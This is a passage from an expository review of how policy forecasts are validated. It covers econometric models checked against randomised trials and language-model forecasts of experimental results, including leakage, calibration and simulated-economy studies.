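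The official forecast had given BART about 15 percent, so McFadden's was much more accurate. But it overestimated bus travel by more than a fifth and underestimated driving alone by four percentage points. McFadden admits that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated how many would need a car or bus to reach a station. An agency that used the model to plan station car parks would have built too few spaces, even though the forecast of BART passengers was nearly perfect.

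The formula may have contributed to the errors. It implies that a new option takes the same proportion of travellers from every existing one. Suppose 80 percent of people drive, 20 percent take the bus, and a new railway attracts 10 percent. The formula then gives 72 percent for driving and 18 percent for buses. If most of the railway's passengers used to take the bus, the true figures might be 78 and 12. The forecast would be exact for the railway but too high for buses and too low for cars, as in the BART results.

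### Forecasting a school subsidy from children's wages

McFadden tested his model on one railway in one city, BART, and the survey could show only how people travelled once it was open. A randomised experiment also shows what would have happened without the policy. In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. The monthly payment rose from 70 pesos in third grade to 255 for girls and 225 for boys in ninth grade. Of 506 villages, 320 chosen at random began receiving payments in autumn 1998, and the other 186 served as the comparison.

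Todd and Wolpin estimated their model on families in the comparison villages, and on families in the other villages before the subsidy payments started. None of these families had received the subsidy, and their direct schooling costs did not vary in a way that could stand in for one. But children give up wages by attending school, and those wages did vary, which helped in estimating how families would respond to a subsidy.

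| Family's yearly income in pesos | Child works | Child attends school |
|---|---|---|
| Parents earn 12,000, child could earn 6,000 | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| The same family with a 2,000 subsidy | 18,000 | 14,000 |
| Parents earn 14,000, child could earn 4,000, no subsidy | 18,000 | 14,000 |

The subsidised family faces the same choice as the better-off family whose child could earn less. If the two kinds of family have similar preferences, the modeller can forecast the subsidy's effect from how often the better-off families already send their children to school.

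In the full model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child will study, work or stay at home. The model rests on strong assumptions. Only 8.4 percent of children aged 12 to 15 worked for pay, so it has to include an estimate of what the others could have earned. It also assumes that a peso of subsidy affects schooling in the same way as a peso of a child's wages. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago built a rival model without that assumption, but they had to estimate it on families who were receiving the subsidy, so those families' data could no longer be used to test the forecast.

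The table compares the forecasts with the experiment's results. Todd and Wolpin made forecasts for three groups of families and calculated the experimental effect in three ways, so each entry is a range.

| Rise in school attendance (percentage points) | Forecast | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| Girls aged 13–15, behind in school, sixth grade complete | 16.2 to 25.9 | 7.1 to 21.2 |
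| Boys aged 13–15, behind in school, sixth grade complete | 13.7 to 19.0 | 0.8 to 5.7 |

The model's forecasts of the subsidy's effect on school attendance were close for girls aged 12 to 15 but too high for boys. Its forecast of boys' attendance in the subsidised villages was still close, at 77.1 percent against an actual 76.3 percent, partly because it underestimated their attendance without the subsidy. In the comparison villages, 72.5 percent of boys attended in 1998, against 68.8 percent in the model. An evaluator who checked only attendance under the subsidy would have missed that the model roughly doubled the policy's effect on boys.

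The forecasts in the table also benefit from observed data, because Todd and Wolpin subtracted families' actual attendance without the subsidy rather than the model's prediction of it. Subtracting the model's prediction raises the forecast to about 11 points for girls, near the top of the experimental range, and to 11 or 12 for boys.

The experiment was too imprecise to show how accurate the model was for boys. It compared 262 boys in subsidised villages with 182 in the others. Even if each boy's attendance was independent of his neighbours', the simple difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 4 points, so an effect of 10 points is still possible. Todd and Wolpin studied only families without land, but in the full sample the effects for boys were similar to those for girls. The model may therefore have been closer to the truth about boys than the table suggests.

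They then used the model to predict the effects of subsidies that nobody had tried. It predicted that if the government stopped paying for grades three to five and raised the payments for grades six to nine by 43 percent, the programme would cost about the same and increase the gain in schooling by roughly a quarter. The experiment alone could not show this because it tested only one schedule of payments. But the redesign moves money towards older children, and the model did worst on children who had finished sixth grade and fallen behind. It overestimated their attendance under the subsidy by 7 percentage points for girls and 8 for boys. These groups were small, so chance may explain part of the error, but a ministry would still want another trial before adopting the new schedule.

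### LaLonde's warning

Evaluators often have an easier task than Todd and Wolpin's, because the programme is already running. They can see what its participants earn and need to estimate only what those people would have earned without the programme. In 1986 Robert LaLonde tested whether economists' standard methods could do even that. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) recounts the study and reanalyses its data.

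The National Supported Work programme gave up to a year of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, including mothers on welfare and men who had left prison or given up drugs. It assigned places at random. The experiment showed that the programme raised yearly earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from national surveys and adjusted for differences such as age, education and past earnings. Many of the estimates were large and negative, which implied that training had lowered earnings. The men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while those in the two main surveys had earned $14,000 and $19,000, and the adjustments could not make up for this difference. Tests of how well each method fitted the data also failed to show which estimates were close to the truth.

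Dehejia and Wahba came to the opposite conclusion in 1999. They took a subset of the men for whom they had two years of past earnings and compared trainees only with similar people in the surveys. Their estimates were close to the experimental result for that subset, $1,794. Imbens and Xu found that several newer methods also came close with the larger survey.

They then applied the same methods to earnings in 1975, before the training began. The training could not have affected those earnings, but every method estimated a large negative effect. The methods had therefore failed to adjust for some differences between the trainees and the survey members. The close match on later earnings may have been luck, and it was weaker evidence than many economists had believed. With the other survey, or with LaLonde's original sample of men, modern methods still failed to reproduce the experimental result.

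### Thirty-seven trials and the nation's tax records

Testing estimates against more experiments makes it less likely that they match by luck. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, compared their estimates with 37 randomised trials of American job training and employment programmes. They had income tax records from 1999 to 2025 covering 327 million adults, whereas LaLonde's larger survey sample had about 16,000 men.

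Their method predicts what each participant would have earned without the programme:

1. A machine-learning model learns to predict the later earnings of people who never took part. It uses five years of past earnings, recent industries, age, sex, family and neighbourhood. The model consists of many decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
2. The researchers apply the model to the participants and subtract predicted earnings from actual earnings.
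3. They check the model's average error on non-participants who resemble the participants, and subtract that too.

Year Up United gives young adults five months of classes and a six-month internship. The method estimated the program's gain at $10,116 a year, compared with $9,627 in the trial. Across the 37 trials, the correlation between the method's estimates and the trial results was 0.93.

The trials' results contain chance error, so Chetty and colleagues remove it much as Vivalt did. The typical gap between the two estimates (the root mean squared error) was $2,333. Chance contributed $1,366 through the trials' control groups and $795 through the model's predictions. Subtracting the squares of these two amounts from the square of the total and taking the square root leaves $1,717, the typical error that would remain however many people the researchers studied. A formal test confirmed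 that the method is biased, though much less than the alternatives.

| Method | Typical bias |
|---|---|
| LaLonde's method and a sample of similar size | $4,485 |
| LaLonde's variables, machine learning, large sample | $3,279 |
| All variables, linear model, large sample | $2,698 |
| All variables, machine learning, large sample | $1,717 |

With chance error added back, the method's error is $2,073, slightly less than the $2,126 for a typical trial. That figure assumes the larger numbers of participants that programmes have outside trials. With the same number of participants as the trials, the method's error rises to $2,257, which is more than a typical trial's. In both cases the method can tell an excellent programme from an average one, but its margin of error is about $4,000. It could not reliably show whether a scheme like the Los Angeles Paid Work Experience programme, which raised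 earnings by about $2,000 in its trial, works at all.

Chetty and colleagues use what they call "digital twins" to predict what participants in a training programme would have earned without it. The method also needs the participants' actual earnings, so a ministry could not use it to forecast the effect of a programme nobody has run. It may be more useful for checking an AI system's forecasts. Fewer than 1 percent of roughly 5,000 American training programmes have had a randomised trial, and estimates for the rest would give evaluators many more effects to compare with the forecasts. Chetty has a financial interest in the method's success because he leads Opportunity Capital, an organisation that uses it to invest in training programmes.

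### From a trial to a national programme

A model that passes one of these tests has predicted how people like those in the trial behaved, at the wages and prices of that time and place. CEDIL's *Combining economic modelling and randomised controlled trials* (2021) warns that trials provide little evidence about other settings. Chetty and colleagues estimate that Year Up United, for example, raised yearly earnings by $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007 and by $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017. A model that exactly matched the trial of 2013 and 2014 but assumed a constant effect would have been very inaccurate for both groups.

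A national programme can also change wages and prices. For example, a city might have 200 unemployed people and 50 vacancies for technicians. A trial trains 100 of them, chosen at random. The trained people take 40 of the jobs and the untrained take 10, so training appears to raise employment by 30 percentage points. If the government then trains all 200, there are still only 50 jobs, and a quarter of them find work, the same share as if it had trained nobody. A model that forecast 30 points would have matched the trial result exactly. This example is extreme, because employers might create jobs once skilled workers are available. But Chetty and colleagues do assume that one person's training has no effect on anyone else's earnings, and comparing their method with trials that make the same assumption cannot test that assumption.

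If a national subsidy draws children out of work, employers may have to pay the remaining child workers more, which makes leaving school more tempting. Todd and Wolpin estimated how large this effect might be in Mexico by assuming a 25 percent rise in children's wages, a figure they chose for illustration because they did not know how employers would respond. With that rise, the subsidy's effect on years of schooling fell to 85 percent of the original forecast for girls and 69 percent for boys. PROGRESA's designers had assigned whole villages to the subsidy, so the experiment would have picked up any quick change in village wages, but slower changes across a region could have come after it ended. A ministry could use an equilibrium model to estimate these slower changes, but it would need separate evidence for that model.

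### Modellers who already know the answer

Modellers who withhold data from estimation may still know what the data show. Todd and Wolpin dated their first version April 2002. Other economists had reported PROGRESA's effects on enrolment in 2000, and Todd had co-written an assessment of the programme that year. A modeller who knows the results can keep revising a model until its forecast matches them, without ever estimating it on the withheld data. If each version has a 10 percent chance of coming close to the known result by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent versions does so is 88 percent. The poor forecasts for boys suggest that Todd and Wolpin either did not revise their model this way or had little success doing so.

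Chetty and colleagues tuned their model without using the trials' control groups, and they also report how the alternatives scored. Still, the trials had already finished, so known results could have influenced the choice of variables, comparison areas and years in which to measure earnings. Matching 37 results by luck is much harder than matching one, but the test would be more convincing if they fixed the method now and applied it to trials that have yet to report. With language models, the same problem can arise even if the modeller does not know the results, because they may have leaked into the training data.

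McFadden's team had a better safeguard because nobody yet knew how many people would ride BART. Modellers can get the same protection by depositing their code and forecast with an outsider before a policy starts, but they may have to wait years for the results. Chetty and colleagues measure earnings up to five years after people enrol, and by then the developer of an AI policy adviser will probably have replaced the system that made the forecast.

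## Testing language models on experiments they have not seen

Researchers publish new experiments all the time, so an evaluator can test a language model's forecasts on many of them without waiting years for one programme to finish. The main difficulty is leakage, meaning that the results may already be in the model's training data.

### Simulated answers to seventy surveys

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans for *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. In a survey experiment, researchers show some participants a message, such as an argument for vaccination, show others a different message or none, and then ask everyone the same questions.

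The forecasts came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The team gave it a description of an imaginary respondent, the message and a survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many respondents and for each version of the message, then compared the average answers. If simulated people who read the message averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale and the others averaged 3.1, the forecast effect was 0.3 points.

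GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. An earlier version of the study, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.85 across a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization cannot explain most of it. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study, notes that averages of GPT-4's forecasts and human ones were more accurate than either alone, and that the model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican respondents.

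The correlations were lower on 15 megastudies with 606 effects, although pooled expert forecasts did no better. A megastudy tests many interventions against one another on the same outcome, which is closer to an official's choice between several ways of reaching one goal. The correlations may be lower because a forecaster can score well across 70 different experiments partly by knowing which topics people are easily swayed on, and that knowledge doesn't help when every intervention has the same target.

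### The right order and the wrong size

GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. As with the trade models, the correlation does not reflect this error. Suppose a tax authority is choosing between four reminder letters to people who owe tax, and a model forecasts exactly double the true effect of each. The forecasts would still correlate perfectly with the true effects.

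| Letter | Forecast extra revenue | Actual extra revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A | £20 million | £10 million |
| B | £40 million | £20 million |
| C | £60 million | £30 million |
| D | £80 million | £40 million |

The correlation is 1, and the model correctly picks letter D. But a treasury that budgets from the forecast will be £40 million short. If sending the letter and handling the replies costs £50 million, the authority expects to gain £30 million but loses £10 million.

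The factor of two by which the model overstates effects is an average over American survey experiments, most of which ask what people think or intend, so halving its forecast for a particular policy may not correct it. The same model might overstate the effect of a tax letter by 20% or by a factor of five, and an official could find out only by comparing its forecasts with the results of real tax letters.

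### Models that have already read the results

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, gauged how serious leakage can be by measuring how much economic data GPT-4o had memorised. They gave the model, whose training data ended in October 2023, the name of a statistic and a date, and asked for the figure.

| Average error (percentage points) | Before training data ended | After |
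|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| US GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Instructing GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 did not work. It still judged correctly whether quarterly growth was above 2.5 percent in 98 percent of the quarters between then and the end of its training data. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40 percent of the time, though that figure covers only a handful of quarters. Hiding identifying details did not work reliably either. When the researchers removed the names, numbers, places and dates from the transcript of a conference call held by the furniture company Ethan Allen, GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year.

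Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that such tests cannot reveal how well a model forecasts. A model that has seen the outcome may give the right answer because it worked it out or because it remembered it, and may give a wrong one because it forecast badly or because it was imitating a forecaster of the time who did not know. They conclude that only outcomes from after the training data ended can show how well a model forecasts, and only if there are enough of them. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of 1,000 old questions correctly and 18 of 25 new ones (72 percent). With 25 answers the standard error is 9 points, so the 8-point gap could be due to chance or to the loss of memorised answers.

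Kaiser, Lohmann and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions*, gave GPT-3.5, an older model, extra training on published studies of measures to change what people eat or waste. On published studies held out from that training, it correctly forecast the direction of the effect 79 percent of the time. On 12 experiments that were still unpublished, it was correct 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for always guessing the most common direction. OpenAI may well have included the held-out studies in GPT-3.5's original training data, which could explain the higher score on them. But 12 experiments are so few that chance could also account for much of the difference.

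An evaluator learns little by asking a current language model to forecast the effects of NAFTA, the Affordable Care Act or Britain's 50 percent tax rate, because its training data describes how each turned out. Researchers are working on partial remedies. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model's apparent skill depends on memorised material, and other teams have trained models only on text written before a chosen date. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for using these models, argues that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design. The most direct design is to wait for new results and compare the model's forecasts with them.

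### Forecasts from plans filed in advance

Vivalt took that approach with economic experiments. Economists often register a plan before they run an experiment, stating whom they will study and what they will measure. Vivalt found 39 papers whose results first became public in 2026 and whose plans were detailed enough to forecast from. Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into forecasting questions, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. Neither model had access to the papers. Most of the questions were then excluded.

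| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written from the plans | 14,103 |
| Matched to a result in the paper | 5,307 |
| Result convertible to a common scale | 3,171 |
| Result is a treatment effect | 3,068 |
| Question and result match closely enough | 1,459 |

The last step also removed 60 questions about how an effect varies with a continuous characteristic, such as age. The checks on matching did not use the forecasts, so they could not favour a model that had done well. But the final sample covers only about a tenth of the questions and leaves out every outcome that the researchers planned to measure but did not report.

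The common scale is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much an outcome varies between people. If test scores have an SD of 100 points, a forecast that misses by 0.05 SD is off by 5 points. Vivalt squared each error, averaged the squares within each paper, and averaged those results across papers, so a paper with 200 questions counted no more than a paper with five. The table covers 862 questions from the 21 papers released in or after May 2026, the only papers on which all six models could be tested.

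| Forecaster | Training or knowledge cut-off | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | | 0.035 |
| Always zero | | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's median miss was 0.053 SD, against 0.082 SD for someone who forecast the average effect in the other papers.

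The cut-off dates are the main guard against leakage, but results often circulate before a paper appears. Vivalt therefore searched for earlier mentions in seminar abstracts, slides, academics' web pages and the press, and dropped the whole paper if any of its results had come out early. The models also had to flag any results they recognised. They flagged none in the 39 papers but did flag some in papers already excluded, so this check can catch at least some leaks. Vivalt also removed the best-forecast papers one by one, up to half of them, and every model still beat the average of the remaining papers. In the table, Claude Opus 4.6 did as well as three models with cut-offs four or five months later, which would be surprising if leaked results explained those models' accuracy.

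Some plans also contained results from small pilots that the researchers had already run. Removing the papers with these plans cut the number of questions from 862 to 251 but raised GPT-6 Astra's error only to 0.023.

### How much of the error is chance

Some of the models' error comes from chance in the experiments, which Vivalt removes by subtracting squared standard errors. Write *f* for the forecast, τ for the true effect and τ̂ for the published estimate. If the model has not seen the result, its error is unrelated to the experiment's chance error, and on average

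(*f* − τ̂)² = (*f* − τ)² + SE²,

where SE is the experiment's standard error. The adjusted error subtracts the last term from every squared error and averages the results:

adjusted error = Σ *w*ᵢ [(*f*ᵢ − τ̂ᵢ)² − SEᵢ²].

The weights *w*ᵢ add up to one and give each paper equal influence. The correction works only without leakage, because a model that had memorised a result would also reproduce its chance error, and subtracting SE² would then push the adjusted error below zero.

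Standard errors were available for 538 of the 862 questions. On those, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.024 before the correction and 0.015 after it, so nearly 40 percent of the apparent error was due to noise in the experimental results. Taking the square root of the corrected figure gives a typical error of 0.12 SD. Forecasting zero every time would give 0.20 SD, which is the typical size of the true effects, so the model's typical error was about 60 percent as large as the effects. An official could use such forecasts to tell a very effective programme from a useless one, but not to choose between two programmes of similar quality.

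A few papers account for much of the error. When Vivalt dropped one paper at a time, GPT-6 Astra's error ranged from 0.018 to 0.022, so one of the 21 papers contributed about a fifth of the total. A few papers also affect how much better the models look than a simple average. On all 36 papers from January onwards, GPT-5.5's squared error was 57 percent lower than the error from using the other papers' average as the forecast. Without the four papers released in January, which reported unusually large effects, it was 29 percent lower.

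Vivalt asked each model for an 80 percent range as well as a single figure. For five of the models, the published effects fell inside these ranges between 74.7 and 82.9 percent of the time. For GPT-5.1, the only clearly overconfident model, they did so 65.3 percent of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a ministry could use the widths to decide which policies most need a trial.

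These results apply to well-described experiments. Nearly all the papers report randomised trials on subjects such as AI tutoring and help for job seekers. Two papers evaluate actual restrictions, on phones in schools and on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, but none covers a change in a national tax or tariff. A trial's result can also differ from the effect of running the same programme nationwide. The models tended to forecast better from longer plans, and a minister's proposal may be only a paragraph long.

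The benchmarks are also easy to beat, since a forecast of zero uses no information about the experiment. Vivalt tried a harder benchmark with older data. It forecast each study's result from the average of the other studies of the same intervention and outcome, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment. Its squared error was 0.035, after scaling for the larger effects in the older data. GPT-6 Astra's squared error was lower, at 0.021, but the difference is not statistically significant.

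### Hiding the treatment from the model

A model can beat simple benchmarks without predicting how one policy's effects will differ from another's. Suppose three training schemes raise employment by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, and a model forecasts 4 points for each because that is the usual effect of such schemes. Its squared error is 86 percent lower than that of a forecast of zero, but its forecasts don't help an official choose between the schemes.

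Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, measured this problem in medicine. Koyun took 7,207 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry, and calculated 9,996 differences between treated patients and a comparison group. The main test used 878 differences from 655 trials with results posted in 2023 or later, all on outcomes that a patient either has or does not have, such as remission. Each model forecast every difference twice. The first time it saw the registered plan. The second time Koyun removed everything that named or described the treatment and left the disease, the outcome, the rules on who could take part, and whether the comparison was a placebo or another drug. The measure of interest is

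interventional skill = 1 − (squared error when told the treatment) / (squared error when not told).

It is zero if knowing the treatment makes no difference. The other two columns show how much of the squared error each model removed compared with always forecasting the average effect in earlier trials.

| Model | Error removed, treatment hidden | Error removed, treatment shown | Interventional skill |
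|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Statistical model trained on earlier trials | 30% | 21% | −0.12 |

Claude Sonnet 5 achieved most of its accuracy in forecasting drug effects without information on which drug the trial tested. With that information, its error fell from 54 to 43 percent of the baseline, a reduction of about a fifth. The gain was barely distinguishable from zero for the two smaller language models, and the statistical model did worse when given the treatment.

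The figure of 0.20 could be too low, because a trial's other details give clues to the hidden treatment. Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed the type of drug correctly from the redacted plans 45 percent of the time, when chance would give 2 percent, so the comparison counts only what a model knows beyond those clues. The figure could also be too high, because Claude Sonnet 5 may have read the results of these trials during training, and a drug's name would make them easier to recall. Koyun could check for leakage only with Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, using 217 differences from trials that finished after its training data ended. Llama's interventional skill was 0.01 on those differences and 0.10 on the rest, but the margins of error were too wide to show whether memory had helped.

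The same comparison matters for policy because an official usually knows the goal already and needs to know which intervention will achieve it. Vivalt's benchmarks do not separate knowledge of the intervention from knowledge of the setting. A model that had learned only that school programmes typically raise test scores by a certain amount could beat both a forecast of zero effect and the average of unrelated papers. An evaluator could rerun Vivalt's test with the interventions removed from the plans, which would require one more set of forecasts, and compare the accuracy with the original results.

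### Why the ranges held in one test and failed in the other

Koyun also found the models badly overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5's 90 percent ranges contained the actual result 70 percent of the time, and the smaller models' ranges did so 58 to 63 percent of the time. In Vivalt's test, most models' ranges contained the result about as often as they should.

The wording of the request probably explains part of the difference. Vivalt told the models to allow for chance in the experiment as well as their own uncertainty about the effect. Koyun asked for a 90 percent range for the difference between the two groups, which a model could take to mean the true difference. In Koyun's trials, chance typically moved a result by about 7 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 5's ranges were on average 23 points wide. Ranges of that width that were right about the true effects but ignored chance would have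 contained roughly 76 percent of the published results, assuming errors follow a bell curve. That would account for about 14 points of the 20-point shortfall.

The models and settings also differed. Vivalt ran most of them at their highest reasoning effort, but the oldest, GPT-5.1, was still overconfident. Drug trials may produce more surprises than the experiments in Vivalt's sample. Whatever the causes, good coverage in one test does not carry over to another subject or prompt, so a ministry would need to check a model's ranges on the kind of forecasts it intends to use.

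### How experts do at the same task

A ministry that does not use a model to forecast a policy's effects will probably ask experts. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on a website where people forecast the results of social science studies. The site had collected 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects.

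The average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well, but forecasters overestimated them, as GPT-4 did. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. These results are a problem for governments, which tend to pick advisers from the relevant field and may find the confident ones more persuasive. DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a small group of consistently good forecasters, so an agency could choose its experts by their forecasting records. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists never consistently beat simple rules of thumb and statistical models, and that they overestimated how well interventions in their own field work.

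Most direct comparisons of models and people on the same experiments involve older models. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's forecasts of one large experiment had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, and the average forecast of 119 experts had 0.87. GPT-3.5, released months before GPT-4, had 0.07. This was a single experiment, but Ashokkumar and colleagues also found that GPT-4 roughly matched pooled human forecasts. The newer models Vivalt tested seem to exaggerate effects much less than GPT-4 did. When GPT-6 Astra's forecasts for two effects differed by 1 SD, the published effects differed by 0.86 SD on average. For a forecaster that doubled every effect, the difference would be 0.5 SD. The improvement may be partly due to the method, since Vivalt asked models for the effect directly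 and Ashokkumar's team calculated it from simulated answers. Vivalt compared the newer models with statistical benchmarks, not with people's forecasts of the same experiments, so the test does not show how far ahead of experts they are.

### How much data a model is worth

A squared error of 0.021 means little to a minister. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, suggest a more practical unit, the equivalent sample size. It is the number of real people whose data a conventional statistical method would need in order to predict as well as the language model does:

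*N*\* = the smallest *N* for which *e*(*N*) ≤ *e*(LLM).

Here *e*(*N*) is the average error of the conventional method after training on *N* people, and *e*(LLM) is the language model's error. Since *e*(*N*) falls as *N* grows and *e*(LLM) stays fixed, *N*\* is the number of people at which the two errors are equal.

The test used a long-running American household survey. GPT-4 predicted four facts about each person from a description that included their age, job, education and family. The survey data came out in October 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023. The table shows the smallest equivalent sample sizes consistent with the data at 95 percent confidence, for two conventional methods.

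| Prediction | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Owns or rents home | 24% wrong | 590 to 676 people |
| Drinks alcohol | 40% wrong | 41 to 59 people |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (typical miss) | 17 to 20 people |
| Smokes | 23% wrong | 1 person |

GPT-4 was wrong about equally often when predicting home ownership and smoking, but a conventional method needed data from hundreds of people to match it on home ownership and almost no data to match it on smoking. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. Most Americans do not smoke, so a method that is given data on a single non-smoker and predicts that nobody smokes will usually be right. The figures apply to one old model and would change with a newer model, a different prompt or a stronger conventional method.

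All four are predictions of facts about people rather than of policy effects. Gao and colleagues show in theory how to extend the measure to treatment effects, even though nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. If a trial assigns half its participants to the treatment, the evaluator multiplies each treated person's outcome by 2 and everyone else's by −2. Suppose that people given free health insurance see a doctor four times a year and similar people without it go three times. The converted figures are 8 and −6, and their average is 1, which is the effect of the insurance. The evaluator can then score the language model and the conventional method on how well each predicts the converted figures.

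A similar but rougher calculation works for Vivalt's results. When a trial divides *N* people equally between two groups, the squared standard error of its estimate is about 4/*N*, measured in SDs. Setting this equal to GPT-6 Astra's adjusted error of 0.0145 gives an *N* of about 280. On average, its forecasts were therefore roughly as accurate as a well-run trial with 280 participants, though the few badly forecast papers lower that average. A tax authority could test a reminder letter on far more people at little cost, so the forecast would save it little. A government that wants to change corporate tax cannot run such a trial and could gain much more from an accurate forecast. However, Vivalt's sample contains no reforms of that kind, so it can't show how well the model would forecast them.

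## Testing simulated populations and institutions

Researchers can use a population of simulated respondents to try out a reform that no government would trial. The simulation gives a prediction for every group in that population, whereas a direct forecast of an average effect gives only one number. An evaluator has to find out which of the group predictions anyone has compared with real-world data.

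### A hundred simulated taxpayers

In the tax simulation by Karten and colleagues, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, plays 100 workers and a tax planner. The simulation runs in a loop:

1. Each worker gets a skill level, which fixes its hourly pay, and a written persona. The skill levels follow the spread of incomes in American census data. One persona is a 32-year-old entrepreneur for whom higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success".
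2. Each worker sees its income, its tax and its past results, and chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week.
3. The program calculates everyone's income, collects the tax and shares the revenue equally among the workers.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat 128 times to make one "tax year", because the workers need about 120 rounds to settle after a change in tax.
5. The planner sees how well off the workers were, moves each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points, and a new tax year begins.

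The planner's final tax rates raised social welfare 93 percent above its level under the actual American rates. A plain search through small changes to the rates raised it by 114 percent. Both gains exist only inside the simulation, which calculates each worker's welfare as

utility = value of take-home income − ψ*l*^δ − penalty if dissatisfied,

where *l* is hours worked, and ψ and δ set how unpleasant work is. Social welfare is the sum of these utilities, with more weight on low earners.

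The language model, Llama, classifies each worker as satisfied or dissatisfied. It classed the entrepreneur as satisfied because he kept 68 cents of his next dollar and his target was 65. Tax rates one bracket out of line with a worker's wishes incur a penalty that halves the worker's utility. A worker who becomes satisfied can therefore double its utility without working or earning more. If nearly all workers did so, welfare would rise by almost 100 percent. This probably explains much of the 93 percent gain, since a typical worker's penalty had almost disappeared by the last tax year. The planner found tax rates that Llama classed as satisfactory to workers such as an entrepreneur or a teacher, and the simulation used those same classifications to score the rates.

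The response to taxes is circular too. If a worker values every dollar equally and faces no penalty, the formula implies that keeping 1 percent more of each dollar raises its hours by 1/(δ − 1) percent. A δ of about 3.9 gives an elasticity of 0.35, and a δ of about 3.2 gives 0.45. In Britain, raising the assumed elasticity from 0.35 to 0.45 cut the expected yield of the 50 percent tax rate by more than three-quarters. The simulation's designers choose δ, and the prompts push workers towards the hours that maximise utility under the formula, for example by telling them that cutting hours lowered their utility. Such a simulation can show what follows from an assumed elasticity, but it provides no evidence about the real one.

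### An economy compared with real data

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) compares much more of its simulation with reality. The simulated households are neural networks trained on American spending surveys from 2014 to 2018. Each year they choose how much to spend and work, and conventional equations for firms, a bank and the government turn those choices into new wages, prices and capital.

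Mi and colleagues tested their model's baseline forecasts against actual economic data. When they started the model from the real economy of 2023, its forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were all within 0.8 percent of the actual figures. Output usually changes by only a few percent a year, so this is less impressive than it sounds. A run that started in 2014 missed the contraction of 2020, and its errors for yearly output growth were about the same as those of a theoretical model the economist Mark Gertler published in 1999.

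A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek set taxes to raise GDP, either unaided or after trying out candidate taxes in the simulated economy. In a scenario with an epidemic in 2020, the reported GDP in 2025 was 10.29 percent higher with the second approach than with the first. But the final score came from the same simulated economy, so the second approach let the model test its taxes on the system used to score them. The gain arose because lower taxes led the simulated households to work 15 percent more hours, and the household networks predicted changes in hours less accurately than anything else. On real households, their squared error for these changes was only 11 percent lower than if they had predicted the average change for everyone.

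Mi and colleagues also compared their model's policy effects with Gertler's. They simulated a government that borrows heavily in the first few years and then returns to its original debt path.

| Short-run effect of early borrowing | Economic World Model | Gertler's model |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | +0.68% | +0.24% |
| Total investment | −2.19% | −1.95% |
| Productive capital | 0 | −1.48% |
| Output | +0.10% | −0.49% |

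The models disagree about whether the borrowing raises or lowers output. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show which is right, because nobody has observed the outcome.

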